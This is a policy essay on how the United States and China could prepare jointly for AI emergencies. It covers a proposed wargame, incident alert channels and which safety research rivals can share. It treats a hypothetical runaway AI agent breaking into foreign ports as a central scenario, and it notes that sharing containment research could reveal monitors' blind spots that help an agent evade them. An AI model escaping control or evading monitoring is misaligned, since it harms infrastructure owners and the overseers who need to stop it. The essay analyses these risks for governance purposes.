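Smith and colleagues at RAND planned to repeat their scenario with players who could trace the attack quickly, had better-protected infrastructure or had response plans. Comparing those runs with the original four could show whether preparation improves a response, but not how a rival would react to the preparation, because the exercise would still have only one team.

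A direct test would randomly assign players to several versions of a game between two rival teams. Each team would divide a budget between speeding up its AI and making it safer. Moving faster would raise a team's chance of winning, but also the chance of a disaster that hurts both teams. Partway through, a runaway AI agent from one team's country would break into the other's ports, and the victims would see only where the traffic came from. Both teams would then decide whether to warn, accuse or retaliate, and divide a second budget.

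| Version | What each team has at the start | What its rival knows about this |
|---|---|---|
| Unprepared | No special protection | Nothing to know |
| Secretly prepared | Backup systems, and a tool for shutting down runaway agents on foreign servers | Nothing |
| Openly prepared | The same backups and tool | Everything |
| Jointly prepared | The same backups and tool, an incident channel and one shared rehearsal | Everything |

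If feeling protected makes people reckless, secretly prepared teams should spend more on speed than unprepared ones, even though their rivals don't know about the preparation. If rivals find preparation threatening, spending on speed should rise further when the preparation is open. If joint planning works as its supporters argue, the channel and rehearsal should bring spending back down and make retaliation rarer. If jointly prepared teams spent as much on speed as openly prepared ones but retaliated less, that would suggest the channel helps manage accidents but doesn't affect the race.

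The researchers would need to set the level of protection carefully, because formal models predict that people hold back from racing until protection passes some threshold. A small trial could find a level of danger at which unprepared teams are roughly split between racing and holding back. Paying players according to the result would give them a stake in it, though a far smaller one than a president has. The people scoring the teams' decisions should not know which version of the exercise they are watching.

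This would take about 232 games, 58 of each version. That would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting a difference, at the usual 5% significance level, if both teams held back in half of the unprepared games but only a quarter of the secretly prepared ones. With three players on each side and three hours per game, the total would be about 4,200 player hours, three times what RAND had logged by autumn 2025. It would be expensive but feasible, especially if students played most of the games and former officials from both countries played enough to show whether they behave differently from the students. Track 2 talks would be the natural place to recruit the former officials, with Chinese participants playing China.

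A survey experiment would be a cheaper first step. Researchers could tell random groups of Americans that China had built AI emergency defences alone, with the United States, or not at all, and then ask whether their own country should speed up. Chinese respondents would read the same stories with the countries reversed. It is possible to reach them, since *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China and the United States, about military AI in January 2026. Some Chinese respondents might hesitate to disagree with official policy, and public opinion is only one influence on leaders in both countries. But if hearing about a rival's defences did not make people more eager to race, it would be harder to argue that public alarm would push their leaders into a race.

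## How can rivals prepare together without strengthening each other?

Joint planning could reduce the pressure to race by changing what rival governments believe about each other and how they handle a crisis. But it requires sharing information, some of which could help a rival build stronger AI or carry out an attack. The governments need activities that bring most of the benefits while revealing little information of this kind.

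### Correcting false beliefs about a rival

Some of the pressure to race may come from mistaken beliefs about rivals. If American officials wrongly assume that China is racing towards superintelligence, they may speed up and give China a real reason to do the same.

Chinese leaders could make a similar mistake. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, argue that if Beijing came to see American AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might cut corners on safety, build up a single national AI champion or bring forward an invasion of Taiwan. Brundage and Werner want Washington to reassure Beijing that the United States does not mean to undermine the party's authority, which would give Chinese leaders more room to be careful.

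But a government that intended harm would offer the same reassurance. Suppose American officials think China is equally likely to be racing or holding back. If China would claim to be holding back in either case, the claim should not change their estimate. Now suppose they ask to inspect a few data centres, and that China would agree 80% of the time if it were holding back but only 20% if it were racing. Their estimate of the chance that China is holding back should then rise from 50% to 80% if it agrees, and fall to 20% if it refuses.

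An offer is more convincing when a state with something to hide would lose more by making it. Brundage and Werner suggest that the US government pay to repair security flaws in open-source software on a large scale. The repairs would protect Chinese computers as well as American ones, so a government planning cyberattacks would have to give up flaws its own hackers could use.

Talks that correct a rival's mistakes also help it gather intelligence. Jeannette Chu, a former export-control official at the US embassy in Beijing, said in July 2026 that without dialogue Americans could not understand China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it", Chow reports. Chinese officials can read her remark, and might respond by sending people who know very little to the talks. Both sides could agree beforehand on a list of questions that each will answer, so that neither learns much more than it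 reveals.

More accurate beliefs about a rival's plans are not always reassuring. After the September summit, Trump said he still intended to outpace China in developing advanced AI (SCSP, 2026, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*). Chinese officials who learned more about American plans might conclude they had underestimated the race.

If talks correct mistakes about a rival's plans, officials who attend should revise their estimates of those plans more than colleagues who see the same intelligence reports but don't attend. The revised estimates should also turn out to be more accurate. Governments could check this internally, though they would probably keep the results secret.

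### Making a shared danger common knowledge

A fact is *common knowledge* between two governments when both know it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on. Two governments can both fear a runaway AI system and still fail to cooperate if each suspects that the other's warnings are a tactic.

*Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026) reports that in September 2026 China's minister of state security published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the country's political regime. At about the same time, China's foreign ministry was dismissing American warnings as fearmongering. According to the headline of ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026), the two countries "each see the other as the problem".

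A joint statement, or a joint review of a real incident, would make it harder for either government to dismiss the danger as something the other made up. In formal models, this helps when each state would hold back if it trusted the other to hold back too.

The two governments could use a questionnaire to measure the effect of their talks. Before and after a round, each delegation would rank a list of AI dangers and guess the other's ranking. If the talks work, the guesses should improve. The rankings might reflect official policy more than private belief, but predicting each other's policy correctly would still be useful.

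Cooperation can also give governments an excuse to keep racing. A president could point to a dialogue with Beijing when legislators ask for limits on AI companies. SCSP notes that Trump had called efforts to constrain AI a "sick conspiracy". Given that view, the September dialogue probably didn't replace any restraint he would otherwise have supported. A similar dialogue could do more harm under a government that was seriously considering limits. One warning sign would be officials citing the channel as a reason to reject domestic rules while rarely testing it. Legislators could ask each year how many test messages the two sides had exchanged and how long the replies took.

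### Finding out who is responsible

In RAND's exercise about a cyberattack of unknown origin, players chose their response according to whom they suspected. Two rival governments could find out who was responsible sooner if they agreed in advance which technical records to exchange, in what format, and who on each side would examine them.

A warning is also evidence about the sender's intentions. Suppose Chinese officials find an AI agent in a port's network and think there is a 60% chance that it is an American operation. They believe Washington would warn them about 70% of accidents, but would send a false warning to disguise only 10% of operations. If a warning arrives, they should lower their estimate from 60% to about 18%. If they believe Washington would disguise half of its operations this way, they should lower it only to about 52%. The channel would lose most of its value if either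 government got a reputation for using it to deceive.

Silence would also be evidence, and with the original numbers, Chinese officials who received no warning should raise their suspicion from 60% to about 82%. This is dangerous because the US government may not know about the accident. Even OpenAI was slow to notice the Hugging Face incident. An incident channel could therefore make an honest government look guilty unless companies report problems quickly.

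A good warning would include details that the recipient can check, such as the server's address and a way to recognise the agent's software. These details would help the recipient remove the agent, even if the recipient doubted the explanation. They would not prove who sent it, because an attacker who built the agent could supply them too.

The recipient may also ignore the warning. Lim and Kok recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. A written technical alert might work better than a call between leaders, because a duty officer could use it to protect a network before anyone decided how to reply.

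The best way to test whether a channel speeds up attribution would be a randomised exercise between rival teams that also counts how often they accuse the wrong culprit. Real incidents are too rare and too different from each other to compare fairly.

### Contacts that later agreements can use

Experts who already know each other may find it easier to negotiate when governments decide to cooperate. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) bases this argument on permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union during the Cold War. RAND partly credits earlier contact between experts for this, and says that a lack of contact hindered similar sharing with China and Pakistan.

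These few cases are weak evidence. American officials had another reason not to help Pakistan, since they feared the country would keep safer weapons at a higher state of readiness. Still, meetings between experts take few resources, and RAND thinks they may be useful even if the participants only restate what they already agree on.

Yaqi Li, a recent graduate in international relations, describes one example in China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation*. Experts from the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have held 12 rounds of talks since October 2019, despite a pandemic, a trade war and two changes of US administration. In 2024 they published a glossary of AI terms with American and Chinese definitions, and they updated it in January 2026.

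Li finds no mechanism for getting the glossary's definitions into American technical standards. He thinks the talks have lasted because private foundations pay for them and they don't depend on either government's support. They may also have lasted because governments can safely ignore them. The talks will have been useful if negotiators borrow the glossary's wording for the incident channel, or if people who met at the talks end up running the channel.

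### Which safety research can rivals share?

Cooperation becomes riskier when it involves technical research. Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues examined the risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They asked four questions about each area of research:

- Would cooperation advance the most capable AI systems, including their dangerous abilities?
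- Would it help a rival catch up or pull ahead?
- Would it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in computer networks?
- Would it give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software?

The table shows their ratings.

| Area | Advances the most capable AI | Helps a rival gain ground | Exposes sensitive information | Gives openings for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
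| Protocols | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |
| Verification | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Evaluations | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Minimal to moderate |
| Infrastructure | Minimal to moderate | Minimal to moderate | Moderate | Moderate |

Protocols are written procedures, such as a standard for reporting incidents. They reveal little to a rival because they mostly record what both sides already know. They can still cause conflict, since governments and companies often push for standards that suit their own interests.

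Verification means checking a claim about an AI system, such as how much computing power a developer used to train it. Rivals can limit the checks to particular facts. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, countries let each other fly unarmed planes over their territory, but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main dangers are that an inspector learns about a data centre's security, or that a partner hides a flaw in the checking tool so it can cheat later. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing these tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

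Working together on evaluations risks revealing ways to make models more capable. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, can improve its answers whether someone is testing it or using it. Sharing computers and software for safety research could let a partner misuse or sabotage them, but a rival would find it harder to hide progress made on shared computers.

These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, and they didn't compare the benefits of each area, so the safest area to share is not necessarily the most useful. Some of the researchers work for the Safe AI Forum, which convenes the International Dialogues on AI Safety, so they may be inclined to favour cooperation. They also keep several ratings low by assuming that partners can avoid the most sensitive topics, which might be the ones that matter most in an emergency.

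#### RAND's more cautious advice

RAND suggests that the United States may be safer avoiding technical cooperation with China altogether. Some safety research has led to more efficient AI designs, which would help Chinese developers who cannot buy the best chips. RAND also warns of spillover from hacking evaluations.

RAND also worries about risk compensation. Sharing AI safety measures, the "seatbelts and brakes", could help Chinese organisations "drive faster and more dangerously". For example, if a system became more controllable but was still unreliable, China's armed forces might give it a role in which it could start a crisis.

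One objection is that China's skilled researchers will discover most of the same techniques anyway. RAND replied in January 2025 that a lead of a few months could still matter if AI progress speeds up. By October 2026, top Chinese models trailed American ones by about 3% on benchmark scores, down from about 15% earlier in the year, according to estimates reported in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). With a gap that small, American safety researchers probably have fewer secrets to protect, but even a minor leak could change who is ahead.

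RAND favors talks on risk-management rules, red lines, incident reporting and how to run a safety institute. It notes that the United States could learn from China about incident reporting, because all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND accepts that even these talks could encourage risk-taking.

RAND and Bucknall's group agree about protocols but seem to disagree about verification, which is highly technical. But RAND's examples all involve research that improves AI models or measures their abilities, and a method for checking how much computing power a developer used does neither. The risk probably depends on whether the work would teach a partner to build something more capable, not on whether it is technical.

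### Applying the criteria to joint planning

Bucknall and colleagues did not assess crisis exercises, and they discuss incident reporting mainly as a subject for common standards. The table roughly applies their criteria to five activities the United States and China could include in joint planning.

| Activity | Main benefit | What could leak | Possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Fewer accidents mistaken for attacks | How a system failed, and how slowly its owner noticed | A short standard form covering effects, affected networks and signs of the agent |
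| Shared definitions and thresholds | Both sides know when to send a warning | Which attacks a state can detect | Define incidents by their visible effects, not by secret test scores |
| Joint exercises | Officials learn whom to call and what to expect | Slow decisions and gaps in legal powers | Use real contacts but invented networks |
| Joint model testing | Each side can trust the other's results | Ways to bring out dangerous abilities | Start with public models and harmless tasks |
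| Exchange of containment research | Developers everywhere can stop runaway agents sooner | Ways to disable AI systems or evade monitoring | Share general designs, but not details of systems in use |

Incident alerts and shared definitions are the safest place to start because they resemble protocols. China Daily reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings recommends "selective sharing", beginning with limited information about incidents and discussions of cases that are already public. Officials could then add details over time, without first negotiating everything each side must disclose.

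The safeguards also reduce some of the benefits. If an exercise takes place in an imaginary country, nobody learns how long a real American court would take to order a shutdown. As a compromise, the real duty officers could use the real line to respond to a break-in at an invented port. Each side would see how quickly the other replied without learning much about its networks.

ITIF, an American technology-policy think tank, summarises an argument by Daniel Castro that the two countries could cooperate on incident reporting and red-team testing without having similar laws. Red-team testing means attacking a model to find its weaknesses, so sharing the results is much riskier than sharing an incident report. The countries could instead run the same harmless tests on their own models and exchange the scores, but each would have to trust the other to report honestly.

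Containment research could bring the largest benefit and is the hardest to share safely. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggests that technical experts discuss how to build sandboxes (closed test environments) that can constrain advanced models. Bucknall and colleagues think that jointly evaluating monitoring and control systems is less risky than testing models directly. It is probably less likely to improve a rival's AI, but a list of a monitoring system's blind spots would also help someone build an agent that evades it. Either country could stop sharing this research if the other sped up its AI development, so it is one of the easier kinds of help to make conditional on restraint.

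### Separating real threats from competition

The Chinese state broadcaster's conditions for talks included separating real security threats from technological competition. In China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026), Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University classes chips, computing power, models and export controls as competition. He counts AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control over AI agents as shared risks. This is a scholar's view in a state-run newspaper, not an official list.

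The separation could give Beijing less reason to fear that safety was a pretext, and Washington less reason to fear that China would demand more chips in exchange for help in an emergency. Negotiators kept chip export controls out of the September alert proposal, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. But the dispute can still affect the talks. By 20 November, new American curbs on AI chips were straining relations again, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

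Many cases could also be either a shared danger or a conflict between the rivals. If a terrorist group steals the weights of an American model, China and the United States share the danger. But if the thief is a Chinese company, Washington would probably see a security threat and Beijing a commercial dispute. American officials might not know who the thief was in the first hours, and a warning to Beijing could alert the thief's own government.

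A practical rule would be to use the channel only for incidents that could harm both countries, whoever owned the AI system. A runaway agent in a port would qualify, but a Chinese company copying an American model's output would not. Stolen weights would qualify once there was evidence that a third party had them. The rule would leave out some cases Washington cares about, but it would make it harder for either government to bring trade complaints into an emergency.

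Competition will also affect the definitions. According to *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026), China wants an equal say when countries set AI standards. A definition that treated every powerful open-weight model as a threat would heavily burden Chinese companies, while one based only on computing power would burden American companies more. Definitions based on what happened in an incident would avoid some of this argument.

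China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, wants China and the United States to "jointly install guardrails and brakes", according to *China warns US against creating ‘iron curtain’ around AI* (2026). This is friendlier than the foreign ministry's response to American calls for a slowdown. The difference suggests that Beijing may accept safety measures more easily if it helps design them, though a general phrase in an interview is weak evidence of what it would sign.

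### Who should host the work?

The US and Chinese governments should handle incident alerts directly, because they can order shutdowns and decide whether to retaliate. Chan stresses that Chinese participants also need a "green light from the top". But a trade dispute could interrupt direct talks.

A wider group of countries would be better placed to agree on definitions. This would be slow, but definitions aren't needed within hours. Other countries would also have less reason to suspect that the two powers had chosen terms to suit themselves. Bucknall and colleagues warn that politics can also make international standards less scientific, so governments would need to let technical experts write the first draft.

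A neutral state could host exercises or keep sealed copies of evidence. Singapore has some relevant experience, having hosted a conference in April 2025 that produced a list of AI safety research priorities, with 88 signatories from 11 countries. A neutral host would still need skilled staff, and either power could pressure it through trade.

Expert dialogues can try out ideas at little political risk, so they are a good place for early exercises, but it is hard to get governments to use the results. Li says American experts who attend the dialogues rarely mix with the security specialists who advise Congress. Chinese experts tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence but makes it harder for Westerners to tell whether they are giving their own opinions. Li suggests hiring people from the dialogues into government, having participants brief officials, and appointing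 people to pass the dialogues' work on to standards bodies.

#### Countries without frontier models

Countries that build no frontier models also have a stake in these arrangements. Runaway agents could damage their hospitals and ports or use their data centres. Some, like Pakistan, also worry that they will lose access to AI because of safety measures. A private arrangement between the United States and China could make these countries less safe, for example if the two agreed to attack a server in Malaysia without asking the Malaysian government.

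These countries can also contribute a lot by disconnecting servers on their own territory, preserving evidence, and confirming or contradicting what the United States and China tell each other. In return, the two powers could promise to warn every country where they know a runaway agent is operating.

Warning more countries would increase the chance that criminals learn about a software flaw before anyone has fixed it. The first message could therefore list only the affected networks and the steps to protect them, and details of the flaw could follow once a patch was ready. Some governments would have nobody able to act even on this first message. Li proposes that the United States and China help countries in Southeast Asia, Africa and Latin America develop the expertise to govern AI. Training officials to handle alerts would suit such a project, because the two powers could do it together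 without revealing much about their own models.
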